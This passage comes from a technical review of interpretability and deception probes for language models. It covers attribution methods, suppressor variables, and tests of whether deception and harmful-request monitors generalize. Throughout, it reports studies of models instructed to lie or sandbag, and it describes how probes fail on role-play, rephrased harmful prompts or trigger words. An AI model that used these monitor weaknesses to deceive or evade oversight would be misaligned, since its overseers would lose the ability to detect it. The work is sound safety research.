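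The toy monitor from the first section ends with a step like this. Its score is $-2 + u + 2l - c$, where $u$ is the output of the ReLU unit, $l$ counts words about lying and $c$ counts courtesies. The sentence "Please ignore the rules and lie" has $u = 4$, $l = 1$ and $c = 1$. With a baseline of zero, every method attributes 4 to $u$, 2 to $l$ and −1 to $c$.

Explaining the probability instead of the logit changes the sizes of the attributions, but with a single baseline all four methods still rank the activations in the same order.

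*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, 2026) compared three attribution methods on a linear probe on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. The methods had a rank correlation of 1.000 over 1,301 features, and their attributions for the same feature never differed by more than a millionth. The paper rightly treats this as a check on its code. The three methods must give the same attributions for a linear probe, so their agreement is not evidence that the explanation is right.

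Intervening on the probe itself is no more informative. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* proves that, on a linear model, the attributions of any group of inputs add up to the effect of removing that group. An attribution can therefore fail an intervention test only if the test measures something other than the probe's logit.

### Credit for an activation that only cancels noise

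Even an exact attribution can mislead someone who wants to know where a model represents deception. Suppose activation $h_1$ is the sum of a deception signal (1 for a lie, 0 otherwise) and the formality of the text, while $h_2$ is the formality alone. A good probe subtracts one from the other:

$$z = h_1 - h_2 - 0.5$$

For a lie with a formality of 3, $h_1 = 4$ and $h_2 = 3$. If the background averages are 1.5 and 1, the attributions are 2.5 for $h_1$ and −2 for $h_2$. The −2 makes formality look like strong evidence of honesty, although the two are unrelated in this example. The probe uses $h_2$ only to remove the formality from $h_1$.

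Statisticians call an input like $h_2$ a suppressor. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) shows that integrated gradients gives a suppressor nonzero attribution in the optimal linear classifier, for any baseline that differs from the input. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) lists Shapley values, layer-wise relevance propagation and several other methods that also attribute importance to suppressors.

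The attribution of −2 correctly describes the probe's calculation, since raising $h_2$ alone would lower the score, but it doesn't justify labeling $h_2$ an "honesty feature".

### From activations back to words

The methods differ again when we trace attribution back through the language model to its input, because the steps from words to activations are not linear. In the toy monitor, every method gives the ReLU unit 4 points. But gradient times input gives the words "ignore" and "rules" 4 points each, while integrated gradients and Shapley values give them 2 each.

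Researchers can choose among several gradient-based attribution methods. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) points out that *attribution patching*, a method commonly applied to the internals of language models, is the same as gradient times input and as integrated gradients with a single step. Relevance patching uses rules from layer-wise relevance propagation to change how gradients pass backwards through the network, then multiplies the result by the input.

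A simpler form of attribution stops at the attention heads, the parts of a layer that copy information between tokens. A head's output is a weighted sum over earlier tokens, so a linear probe's score splits into one term per head and source token if the normalization factors are held fixed. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) uses this split for probes that recognize relations, such as the one between a person and their employer. Each term's sign shows whether it is evidence for the relation (positive) or against it (negative).

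This split takes the attention weights as given, so it doesn't explain why a head attended to a token. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) gives the example of heads that continue the pattern "A B … A" with "B". Attribution that takes the attention weights as given highlights only "B", even though the two A's led the head to attend to it.

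The same paper uses integrated gradients with ten steps to trace groups of activations back to the input. The scores were usually spread so evenly over the tokens that the highlights were invisible, and the paper's display lets users scale up the scores. Scaling makes the highlights readable, but it can also make small, meaningless differences look like a finding.

### Methods that agree with one another but not with the effects

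Xie and Al-Moubayed added a second, nonlinear probe with a layer of 32 ReLU units to get a real comparison between attribution methods. Both probes predict whether a movie review is positive from sparse autoencoder features of GPT-2's activations at the last token. The linear probe is right 76% of the time and the nonlinear one 74%.

On the nonlinear probe, the rank correlation across 116 features was 0.80 between integrated gradients and gradient times input, 0.62 between integrated gradients and SHAP, and 0.42 between SHAP and gradient times input. Some of this agreement still arises because all three methods depend on how far a feature is from its background level. The size of the probe's weights, which doesn't include that distance, had a correlation of at most 0.04 with any of the three methods.

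Xie and Al-Moubayed then increased one feature at a time inside GPT-2 and measured how this changed the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word. The table shows the rank correlation between each score and the measured effect. Asterisks mark results that remain significant after correcting for the number of tests.

| Score | Size of the effect | Direction of the effect |
|---|---|---|
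| Linear probe: all three methods | 0.26* | −0.05 |
| Linear probe: weight alone | 0.10 | 0.41* |
| Nonlinear probe: SHAP | 0.28* | −0.16 |
| Nonlinear probe: integrated gradients | 0.28* | −0.05 |
| Nonlinear probe: gradient times input | 0.20 | −0.03 |

Attribution predicted the size of an effect weakly and its direction not at all, while the linear probe's plain weights did predict direction. Averaging probably explains much of this. Each attribution in the table is a mean over 2,000 reviews, which for the linear probe equals

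$$w_j (\bar h_j - \mu_j)$$

where $\bar h_j$ is the feature's average over those reviews and $\mu_j$ its average over 100 background reviews. Both samples come from the same collection, so the difference between the averages is mostly chance, and its sign can easily reverse the sign of the weight. Attributions for single reviews don't have this problem. Among features active in a review, they predicted direction better than the averages did, but their correlations with the measured direction were still only 0.14 for the linear probe and 0.09 for the nonlinear one.

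The larger issue is that the attributions explain the probe, but the experiment measured GPT-2's next word. The researchers chose this measure because they wanted to know what matters to the language model. The weak correlations therefore don't show that the formulas failed to explain the probe, and such a failure would be impossible for the linear probe.

### Inserted and deleted sentiment

Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences to change their sentiment, so they knew what caused each change. For one set, they deleted the only emotional word from a review. For the other, they added a clause such as "it was wonderful" to a neutral sentence. They then checked whether attribution ranked the features that had changed above randomly chosen ones. They measured this with AUROC, the probability that a changed feature ranks above an unchanged one, so 0.5 is chance.

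| Score | Word inserted | Word deleted |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP for the single sentence | 0.792 | 0.520 |
| SHAP averaged over many sentences | 0.792 | 0.509 |
| Probe weight alone | 0.610 | 0.503 |

The deletions did shift GPT-2's preference between the two words in the expected direction in 77% of pairs. The researchers suspect that a deletion changes many features slightly, so no single feature stands out.

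Another reason, suggested by the formula for a linear probe, is that the absence of a rare feature can hardly ever rank high when the baseline is an average. Suppose a feature is active in 5% of texts, always with a strength of 10, so its average is 0.5. Its attribution is $9.5\,w_j$ when it is present and $-0.5\,w_j$ when it is absent, which is 19 times smaller in magnitude.

This matters for monitors that label a message honest because it lacks signs of deception. Attribution might clearly show why such a monitor flagged one message, but give only tiny scores to the missing signs that led it to clear another. These scores get smaller as deception becomes rarer in the background sample.

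The experiment only weakly supports that prediction, though. It covers one layer of a model with 124 million parameters, and sentiment is a much simpler property than deception. The two edits also differ in position as well as direction, since the inserted clause comes at the end of the sentence, next to the token that the probe reads, while a deleted word can be anywhere. To separate the effects of position and direction, one could use the same pair of sentences twice, first as an insertion and then as a deletion.

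### Explaining the verdict or the behavior

Suppose a language model stores two copies of information about whether a statement is true. Its later layers use the first copy to choose an answer, while a probe reads the second. Attribution correctly traces the probe's output entirely to the second copy, but erasing that copy changes the probe's output without changing the model's answer.

The features we need to find depend on our purpose. We need the features behind a monitor's verdict to explain why it raised a false alarm, and the features behind the model's answer to explain why the model lies or to stop it from lying.

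Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, compared the two on Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google. They instructed the model to give the wrong "True" or "False" answer about simple facts, such as which country a city is in. Their probe was a direction that other researchers had developed to detect truth, and it separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98.

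They ranked 16,384 sparse autoencoder features twice, first by $|w \cdot d_i|$, the size of the probe's weight on feature $i$, and then by the gradient of the model's answer, measured as the logit of "True" minus the logit of "False". The two top 100s shared 12 features. Chance alone would produce fewer than one, so the rankings are related, but the overlap is small.

The researchers then removed groups of features and counted how many answers flipped. Removing 16 features that were on both top lists flipped 13% of answers, and removing 54 flipped 27%. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. When the researchers chose the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half, the gap between shared and probe-only features was smaller, at 12.2% versus 8.5%.

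### Weights are not attributions

The first ranking uses only the size of each feature's weight, $|w \cdot d_i|$, and leaves out how active the feature is. For a linear probe, a feature's attribution is its weight multiplied by its activation's distance from the baseline. A feature that never activates contributes nothing, even if its weight is large.

Tiwari and colleagues also tested a way of selecting features that uses both $f_i$ and $w \cdot d_i$. They trained a mask to reproduce the probe's score from as few feature contributions $f_i\,(w \cdot d_i)$ as possible. The table compares groups of 16 features.

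| Features removed | Answers flipped | Relative change in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Selected by contribution (weight and activation) | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| Shared by the probe and gradient rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Largest probe weights | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Largest gradients of the model's answer | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

The features selected by contribution had the largest effect on both the probe and the answers. Removing the probe's entire direction flipped 18.1% of answers, barely more than removing these 16 features. Explaining the probe's verdict therefore also explained the model's behavior fairly well here, and better than the gradient of the behavior did. The usual summary of the study, that a probe's features are not the model's features, is accurate for the probe's weights but understates how well attribution works. These results call for some caution because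 the mask was fitted to the same collection of statements, without the separate test half that the researchers used for the shared features.

"Behavior" also has a narrow meaning in this experiment. Removing 16 shared features flipped 90 answers, 86 of them from "True" to "False". This is partly because the model had answered "True" 710 times out of 800, but "True" answers also flipped at a higher rate (12%, compared with 4% of "False" answers). Removing the features made the model say "False" more often but did not make it more honest, and the share of factually correct answers fell from 40% to 33%.

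Removing more features didn't always have a larger effect. The flip rate peaked at 31% after removing 96 shared features and fell to 10% after removing all 126, because the lowest-ranked features pushed the answer the other way. Both rankings use absolute values, so they don't show the direction of each feature's effect.

### When the features or the weights can't be trusted

Explanations in terms of sparse autoencoder features also depend on how much of the probe's signal the autoencoder keeps. Tiwari and colleagues tested their method on a probe for Qwen3-8B, another open model, that detects code written to pass the visible tests without solving the problem. The autoencoder's reconstruction kept only 26% of the score difference that the probe relied on. Removing 50 selected features flipped 32.7% of the probe's classifications on the reconstruction but only 2.1% on the real activations.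 An explanation based on these features would look convincing but miss most of what the probe uses. Comparing the probe's scores before and after reconstruction can detect this problem and takes little compute.

A truth probe trained by ordinary logistic regression showed another problem. Changing the penalty on large weights barely affected training accuracy, which stayed between 98% and 100%, but it greatly changed which 30 features were most important. The top 30 under the strongest penalty and the top 30 with no penalty had an overlap of only 0.07, measured as the number of shared features divided by the number in either list. Each list explains its own probe exactly, so the lists differ because the probes do. Before using such a list to draw conclusions about the language model, researchers should check that it stays similar when the training settings change.

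### Tracing a probe's score through the model

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, use circuit tracing to follow a probe's score back through the whole network. Researchers usually apply this technique to the logit of the next word. It replaces the network's multilayer perceptrons with sparse features that reproduce their output, holds the remaining nonlinear steps fixed, and tracks each feature's influence on later ones.

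Attribution gives different explanations depending on which output it starts from. Suppose a model reads a news report that quotes an insult and predicts "removed" as the next word, as in "the platform removed the post". Tracing that word shows how the model used the sentence's grammar and topic, while tracing a toxicity probe's score shows how it recognized the insult.

For 50 prompts per concept, they made both kinds of trace in Gemma-2-2B, then removed either the features found in only one trace or those found in both. Each entry below gives the average probe score, followed by the share of prompts whose most likely next word changed.

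| Concept | Intact model | Without probe-only features | Without word-only features | Without shared features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 102.5 | 41.3 (0%) | 101.8 (100%) | 36.5 (38%) |
| Sentiment | 28.3 | −12.1 (0%) | 28.7 (100%) | 0.6 (30%) |
| Reasoning | −21.4 | −16.4 (0%) | −20.9 (92%) | −11.2 (17%) |
| Truthfulness | 41.9 | 29.8 (25%) | 41.8 (100%) | 2.9 (67%) |

The zeros in the second column are the best evidence here that the probe's verdict and the model's output can have different causes. For toxicity, removing about 190 features cut the probe's score by more than half but changed none of the next words. The drop shows that the traced features matter to the probe, and removing them was a real test of the trace because they act through many layers.

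The last column is evidence against Palit and colleagues' further conclusion that separate circuits produce the concept and the output. For three of the four concepts, removing the shared features changed the probe's score more than removing the probe-only features did. The overlap was largest for truthfulness, the concept closest to deception. The changes in the next word also need to be compared with the effect of removing random features, since the word-only groups contained roughly 300 to 540 features and removing that many might disrupt almost any prediction. A change in the next word also doesn't necessarily mean a change in how toxic or truthful the model is.

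The researchers also looked at which features best predicted each probe's score, and some of these reveal shortcuts. For the sentiment probe, the most informative feature appeared in 87 of 100 traces and was equally active for positive and negative reviews, so it seems to respond to movie reviews in general. For the truthfulness probe, one of the strongest signs of falsehood was a feature for place names, and many false statements in the training data placed cities in the wrong country. This gives developers good reason to test the probe on statements without place names.

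### Matched pairs and the missing intercept

With two matched inputs, a linear probe's explanation doesn't need an artificial baseline. Jiao and Anderson (2026), in *Agent Safety from Within*, use this for a probe that judges whether an AI agent's record of messages and tool calls is safe. For an unsafe record $h^+$ and its safe partner $h^-$, the contribution of activation $j$ is

$$a_j = w_j (h^+_j - h^-_j)$$

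The constant $b$ appears in both logits and cancels, so the contributions add up exactly to the difference between the two logits. This is the same formula as before, with the safe record as the baseline.

They compared two kinds of danger, using pairs of safe and unsafe examples. In the first kind of pair, the messages and actions are identical and only a tool's description differs. For example, a login tool's inputs are called "username" and "password" in the safe version but "u" and "p", with no explanation, in the unsafe one. In the second kind, an agent refuses a harmful request in the safe version and fulfills it in the unsafe one.

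The probe has 2,560 activations as inputs. For unsafe tool use, 23 of them accounted for half of the average score difference, and for harmful content, 16 did. The 23 accounted for only 11% of the harmful-content difference, and the 16 for only 1% of the tool-use difference, which suggests that the probe detects the two dangers in largely different ways. These numbers may exaggerate how concentrated the evidence is, because positive and negative contributions cancel. If one activation contributes 3 and all the others together contribute −2, the total is 1, and the first activation contributes three times that.

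To test whether the model only notices a badly written description, Jiao and Anderson ran a control in which they made the same edit to a tool that the agent never used. A direction computed from the pairs ranked the unsafe record above the safe one 98% of the time, but ranked the control above the safe one only 54% of the time, close to chance. They ran this control on the direction, not on the probe they explained. Running it on the probe's contributions too would show whether the 23 activations respond to the danger or to the wording.

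The study also found an extreme gap between verdict and behavior in guard models, which are language models that other developers trained to label content as safe or unsafe. A direction inside these models ranked up to 94% of the tool pairs correctly, yet the models' own outputs did no better than chance. A probe can therefore rely on information that barely affects the model's output.

In Jiao and Anderson's monitor, a second model processes the record, and the probe reads that model's activations rather than those of the agent that acts. Attribution can explain why the monitor flagged an action, but it can't show what inside the agent caused the action.

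### Deception scores for single tokens

Many deception probes score every token in an answer and average the results. For an answer of $T$ tokens, with activations $h_t$ at token $t$ and no constant, the verdict is

$$z = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} w \cdot h_t$$

Each token's score divided by $T$ is an exact share of the verdict, so a colored map of these scores attributes the verdict to token positions. The map can look like an attribution to words, but the activations at a position also carry information from earlier text.

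In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B the same unfinished true statement under two instructions, one calling the model an honest assistant and the other a deceptive one. The statement, about a topic such as Pluto's loss of planet status, stops before the end, so the model could still finish it with a lie. The probe's scores for the statement's tokens differ between the two versions, although the tokens are identical.

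A high score on "Pluto" therefore shows that the probe picks up the signal at that word, not that the word itself is suspicious. If we traced the difference between the two verdicts back to the input words, all of it would go to "honest" and "deceptive" in the instructions, because nothing else differs. The probe scores and the input attributions would both be correct, but anyone who used the probe scores to find the source of the signal would pick the wrong words.

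Bajwa and Poesio also tested whether probe directions affect behavior by adding them to the model's activations. They measured whether the model then judged an honest transcript to be deceptive, and whether another language model rated the first model's replies as more deceptive. Directions that detect deception changed the model's judgments much more than its replies. On a set of role-playing scenarios, adding a direction at the highest strength moved the model's judgment by 35% of the gap between honest and deceptive transcripts. The rating of its replies moved by at most 1.3 points on a ten-point scale at any strength. Each rating is an average over only 24 replies, and nobody checked the ratings against human ones.

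One of the two measures can rise while the other falls. In a test of sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief), one direction raised the replies' sycophancy rating from about 1 to 9.4, while the model became less likely to judge a transcript sycophantic. The replies also became much less coherent, so the direction may have damaged the model as well as making it more agreeable.

The effect of adding a direction also depended on the method used to find it. For deception, logistic regression perfectly separated held-out examples of the training type, but adding its direction hardly changed the model's judgment and sometimes changed it the wrong way. The difference between the average deceptive and average honest activations separated those examples equally well, and adding it had a much larger effect. Suppressors could be the reason. In the formality example, logistic regression would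 learn weights of roughly equal size and opposite sign for $h_1$ and $h_2$, while the difference of averages would be 1 for $h_1$ and 0 for $h_2$. Adding the logistic regression direction would raise the deception signal but also disturb formality, which the probe had used only to cancel noise.

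## Tests of whether deception and misuse probes work on new data

We can learn about deception by explaining a probe's output only if the probe detects deception. High accuracy on data that resembles the training data is weak evidence that it does, because a probe has thousands of weights and each training label is only a yes or no.

### How many random labels a probe can fit

Suppose we collect activation vectors for $n$ texts and toss a coin to label each one "deceptive" or "honest". In 1965, Thomas Cover worked out how often a linear boundary can still separate the two groups perfectly. For $n$ points in $d$ dimensions and a boundary through the origin, the probability is

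$$P(n, d) = \frac{1}{2^{\,n-1}} \sum_{k=0}^{d-1} \binom{n-1}{k}$$

This equals the chance of getting fewer than $d$ heads in $n-1$ coin tosses, which is exactly one half when $n = 2d$. A probe on Llama-3.1-8B's 4,096-dimensional activation vectors therefore has an even chance of separating 8,192 randomly labelled texts. It will almost certainly succeed with 7,800 texts and fail with 8,600. Including the constant $b$ in the probe's formula raises the number of texts that gives an even chance by only two.

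Many probes have fewer than 1,000 training examples, so a perfect fit to the training data is almost no evidence that a probe will work on new data. But the theorem assumes that the points have no special alignment and that the weights can be any size, so a penalty on large weights makes random labels harder to fit.

A probe that has memorized labels assigned by coin toss would get 50% accuracy on new texts, so a test on held-out examples detects memorization. But held-out examples from the same dataset share its quirks, so a probe that has learned a phrase common to all the deceptive examples will pass the test.

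### Control tasks, with two classes and with many

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed pairing each probe's real task with a control task that can be solved only by memorizing. The real task was to label every word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech, using activations from ELMo, an early language model. In the control task, each word in the vocabulary gets a random label and keeps it wherever it appears. Grammar doesn't predict these labels, so the probe has to learn which word has which label. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

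| Probe | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The more complex probe is barely better at grammar but much better at memorizing, so its high accuracy says less about ELMo.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks don't resemble language, since "love" can be a noun or a verb in real sentences but always has the same label in the control. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control accuracy dropped when the probes read a language model with random weights, so control accuracy depends on how easily the activations reveal each word, as well as on the probe. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how compactly a probe can encode the labels, which needs less tuning.

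A rough count suggests that memorizing is easier for linear probes with 45 classes than with two. With two classes, there are $d$ weights and each label carries 1 bit. With $K$ classes, there are effectively $(K-1)d$ weights and each label carries at most $\log_2 K$ bits, so 45 classes allow about eight times as many weights per bit.

The experiments don't settle the question. Hewitt and Liang's other control task has three random behaviors instead of 45 labels, and the simplest probe scored higher on it, at 82.4%. But that probe also had a different design and took the whole sentence as input. *Refit the Probe* (2026) shuffled labels between whole sequences so that memorizing couldn't help. Its control probes performed at chance in every task, scoring 0.50 with two classes and about 0.24 and 0.18 with more.

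Shortcuts do work better when there are only two classes. If every deceptive example in a dataset is a role-play and no honest one is, a probe that detects role-play classifies every example correctly. With 45 classes, a single yes-or-no property can only split the examples into two groups, so it can't solve the whole task.

A good control for a monitor preserves the suspected shortcut and randomizes the rest. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for probes that predict success or failure from activations at different positions. Some positions succeed more often than others, so the control shuffles labels within each position, which preserves that position's success rate. The real probes beat this control by an average AUROC of 0.284 on one language model and 0.263 on another. For a deception probe, one could shuffle labels among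 answers on the same topic. Any advantage over that control couldn't come from recognizing topics where lies are more common.

### Looking for truth without labels

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to avoid labels altogether, since people can't always tell which statements are true. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), takes a yes-or-no question and writes it out with each answer. It subtracts the average activations for all "yes" versions and for all "no" versions, so that the probe can't simply read the last word. The probe then gives a probability $p^+$ that the "yes" version is true and $p^-$ that the "no" version is. Training minimizes

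$$L = \big[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\big]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

The first term requires the two probabilities to add up to 1. A probe that outputs 0.5 for every input would satisfy this term, so the second term excludes that degenerate solution by rewarding confidence.

| $p^+$ | $p^-$ | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
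| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy across ten datasets and five language models. Asking the models directly gave 67.2% after a correction for their bias towards one answer, and logistic regression trained with labels gave 83.7%.

The last two rows of the table have the same loss, so CCS can't determine which side of the boundary is "true". Burns and colleagues tried both readings on each test set and reported the better accuracy. With 400 test questions, choosing the better reading would raise the accuracy of random guessing only to about 52%, so it doesn't explain the result. Anyone using CCS as a monitor would still need some labels, or another method, to tell which verdict means "false".

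A more serious objection came from Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*. Let $h$ be any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it has an even number of words. A probe with $p^+ = h$ and $p^- = 1 - h$ has

$$L = \big[h - (1 - (1 - h))\big]^2 + \min(h, 1-h)^2 = 0$$

This is the lowest possible loss, even though the probe has nothing to do with truth. They also prove that, once a small bias in the formula is corrected, one can make any CCS probe give any desired set of verdicts without changing the loss, by replacing each of the two probabilities with one minus its value wherever the verdict should change.

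These proofs show that such probes exist, but they might not be linear, and training might never find them. Cover's theorem partly addresses the first concern. A dataset of 600 training questions in one wording gives 1,200 data points, and a linear probe on 4,096 activations can label that many points in any way if they are in general position.

Farquhar and colleagues added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of movie review prompts and trained probes on Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. The probes' accuracy at judging whether reviews were positive fell to 50%, the level of chance, while many of the probes trained with contrast-consistent search (CCS) identified the added word every time. In a more realistic version, the prompt mentioned whether a character called Alice thought the review was positive, and the probes learned to detect Alice's opinion instead of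 the review's sentiment.

CCS seems to find whichever binary feature is most prominent. Subtracting the averages removes the difference between "yes" and "no", but *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) notes that the next most prominent feature may not be knowledge either.

### Deception probes on other kinds of deception

Most deception probes use labels, which usually come from instructions. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3.3-70B the same simple factual statements with an instruction to be either honest or deceptive, and trained a probe to tell the two cases apart. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports that the probe's AUROC was above 0.96 on quite different tests, such as concealing insider trading and deliberately failing evaluations (sandbagging). The probe also sometimes flagged completely honest responses,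 and later work found that such probes often flag fiction and role-play.

Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes of this type on Gemma 2 9B, varying the instructions, the facts, the layer and the tokens. The choice of instruction pair explained 70.6% of the variance in AUROC, compared with 2.7% for the layer, 2.5% for the set of facts and 0.6% for the choice of tokens. On Llama-3.3-70B, the instruction pair explained 71.0%. These percentages come from a validation sample of only 150 responses. They also depend on how much each factor varied, and the Gemma comparison covered dozens of instruction pairs but only three layers.

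They then tested probes on ten datasets of deceptive and honest responses.

| Probe | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Default instructions | 0.689 on average |
| Best single probe, chosen on validation data | 0.721 on average |
| Best targeted probe for each dataset | 0.797 on average |
| Trained on the same dataset | At least 0.993 on nine of ten |

The third row is optimistic because the researchers used each dataset's own labels to pick the best probe for it. The choice was not all luck, though, because when they split each dataset in half, the best probe on one half was also the best on the other 45% of the time, compared with 6% by chance. In another test, with 16 generated datasets, one for each type of deception, the probe built for that type ranked among the top three in eight cases, compared with three expected by chance.

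The biggest improvement was on questions from MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to lie about facts they know. The default probe had an AUROC of 0.374 and the best targeted probe had 0.697. An AUROC below 0.5 means that the probe tended to score honest answers as more deceptive than lies. Reversing the default probe's scores would have given 0.626, so most of the improvement came from correcting this reversed ranking. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the default probe flags honesty when a role calls for lying, such as when a company spokesperson admits a fault.

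### How many directions encode deception?

In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) asked language models to argue for right or wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. They used four Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters and two DeepSeek reasoning models. Probes on the smallest models did no better than chance, while the best, on the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, exceeded 90% accuracy on the same kind of generated arguments used in training. Boxo and colleagues acknowledge that arguing for a wrong answer on request may not be true deception.

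The researchers also trained a probe, removed its direction from the activations, trained another on what was left, and repeated this until accuracy fell to chance. This took about 20 rounds for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and nearly 100 for two larger models. With limited data, each probe only approximates the best direction, so removing it leaves some of the same signal for the next probe. The number of rounds therefore doesn't show how many separate mechanisms for deception a model has. Testing each direction on a new kind of deception would show which ones capture something more general than the style of these arguments.

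Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, looked for directions in a model's activations that detect deception on new datasets. They trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B using role-play scenarios and tested them on three other datasets, two with responses about insider trading and one with sandbagging. They divided the activations into principal components, which are the directions in which the training data vary most, and kept the first 100.

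| Probe | Insider trading, report | Insider trading, confirm | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play data, all activations | 0.706 | 0.874 | 0.606 |
| Role-play data, components chosen using test labels | 0.929 | – | 0.832 |
| Role-play data, 19 components chosen by a language model | 0.881 | – | 0.662 |
| Trained on the new dataset itself, 100 components | 0.936 | 0.950 | 0.869 |

In the second row, the probe learned its weights from role-play data alone, but the researchers used labels from the new dataset to choose 8 to 15 components. A developer without those labels might not be able to match this result. Still, the role-play data contained nearly all the information needed, and the ordinary probe gave too much weight to the wrong components.

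Using fewer inputs is not enough to make a probe work on new data. By Cover's theorem, a probe on 15 components has an even chance of fitting only about 30 random labels, but the probe did far worse on the two harder datasets when its 15 components were chosen by how much the data vary along them.

In the practical proposal, shown in the third row, a language model read the training texts at the extremes of each component and judged whether the contrast between them would carry over to other situations. This closed 78% of the gap between the first two rows on the insider trading reports but only 25% on sandbagging. The study covers one model and one source of training data. Removing the chosen components while the model runs would also help test whether the descriptions are right.

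More training data doesn't necessarily fix poor transfer. Developers may have few real examples of deception but plenty of honest ones. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained honesty probes on 1 to 10 dishonest answers from Llama-3.3-70B. Using 340 honest answers, instead of an equal number of honest and dishonest ones, raised the average AUROC of the five best probe designs by 0.055. The same experiment with spam emails produced a gain of 0.045. When they tested the email probes on text messages, the gain shrank to 0.012, and the share of spam caught at a 1% false alarm rate fell by about 3 percentage points.

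### Harmful requests: phrasing, trigger words and a reply

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) found much larger failures in probes for harmful requests. They trained each probe on harmless instructions from Alpaca and harmful prompts from either BeaverTails or ForbiddenQuestions. Accuracy was above 98% on held-out prompts from the same sets, but between 0% and 43% on new sets of harmful prompts.

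Each new set contains only one class, so "accuracy" on a harmful set is the share of prompts that the probe flagged. A probe that never flagged anything would get 0% on every harmful set and 100% on every harmless one, so we need both kinds of set to interpret the figures. The table shows four of the 14 combinations, with Dolly as the harmless set.

| Language model and harmful training set | Dolly flagged (harmless) | HarmBench flagged (harmful) | AdvBench flagged (harmful) |
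|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, BeaverTails | 14.0% | 29.0% | 41.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, BeaverTails | 16.0% | 30.5% | 43.4% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, ForbiddenQuestions | 5.4% | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| Gemma-3-27B, ForbiddenQuestions | 10.2% | 0.0% | 1.2% |

In 9 of the 14 combinations, the probes flagged a larger share of the harmless prompts in Dolly than of the harmful prompts in HarmBench. A threshold set too high can't explain this alone, because the probes would still flag fewer harmless prompts than harmful ones. One likely reason is that Alpaca consists of instructions and ForbiddenQuestions of questions. A probe that learned this difference would treat a harmful instruction as harmless.

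Wang and colleagues tested this kind of explanation. They had a language model replace the harmful content of each prompt but keep the sentence structure, so a request about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes correctly classified only 8% to 37% of these new prompts as harmless. When the researchers also changed the phrasing of prompts from two of the sets, the figure rose to between 83% and 100%. Trigger words also mattered, as the probes wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of harmless questions with alarming vocabulary, such as how to kill a Python process.

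A simple word-counting classifier also scored 84% to 100% on the original datasets. Vocabulary alone is therefore enough to solve them, and high accuracy on them is weak evidence that a probe detects more than word choice. When asked whether a prompt was harmful, the language models answered correctly at least 96% of the time, so the probes failed to use information that the models had.

David and Fomin (2026) use a similar idea in *Prompted to Discriminate*. They ask the model to classify the message, then apply the probe to the activations at the end of that request. Both work at Zenity, a company that sells AI security products. They use 13 datasets and leave the test dataset out of training, so each probe trains on many sources instead of two. The results below are for the two harmful datasets that Wang and colleagues also used. Each column shows the value without the classification request,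 then with it.

| Language model and dataset | AUROC | Harmful prompts caught at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, AdvBench | 0.983 → 0.996 | 78% → 94% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, HarmBench | 0.809 → 0.911 | 24% → 45% |
| Gemma-4-12B, AdvBench | 0.980 → 0.993 | 21% → 84% |
| Gemma-4-12B, HarmBench | 0.851 → 0.921 | 17% → 62% |

Even without the request, these probes rank new harmful prompts well above most harmless ones, so probes can avoid near-total failure on new data. Training on more sources probably explains much of the difference from Wang and colleagues' results, though the models, probes and measures also differ.

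Averaged over nine harmful datasets, the request raised AUROC by 0.038 on Llama, 0.032 on Gemma and 0.006 on Qwen. Asking for a label of "A" or "B", without saying what the letters meant, raised AUROC about as much on Llama and Gemma. Naming the real classes helped more at a strict threshold, where the probe on Llama caught a share of harmful prompts about 28 percentage points higher than with the unexplained letters.

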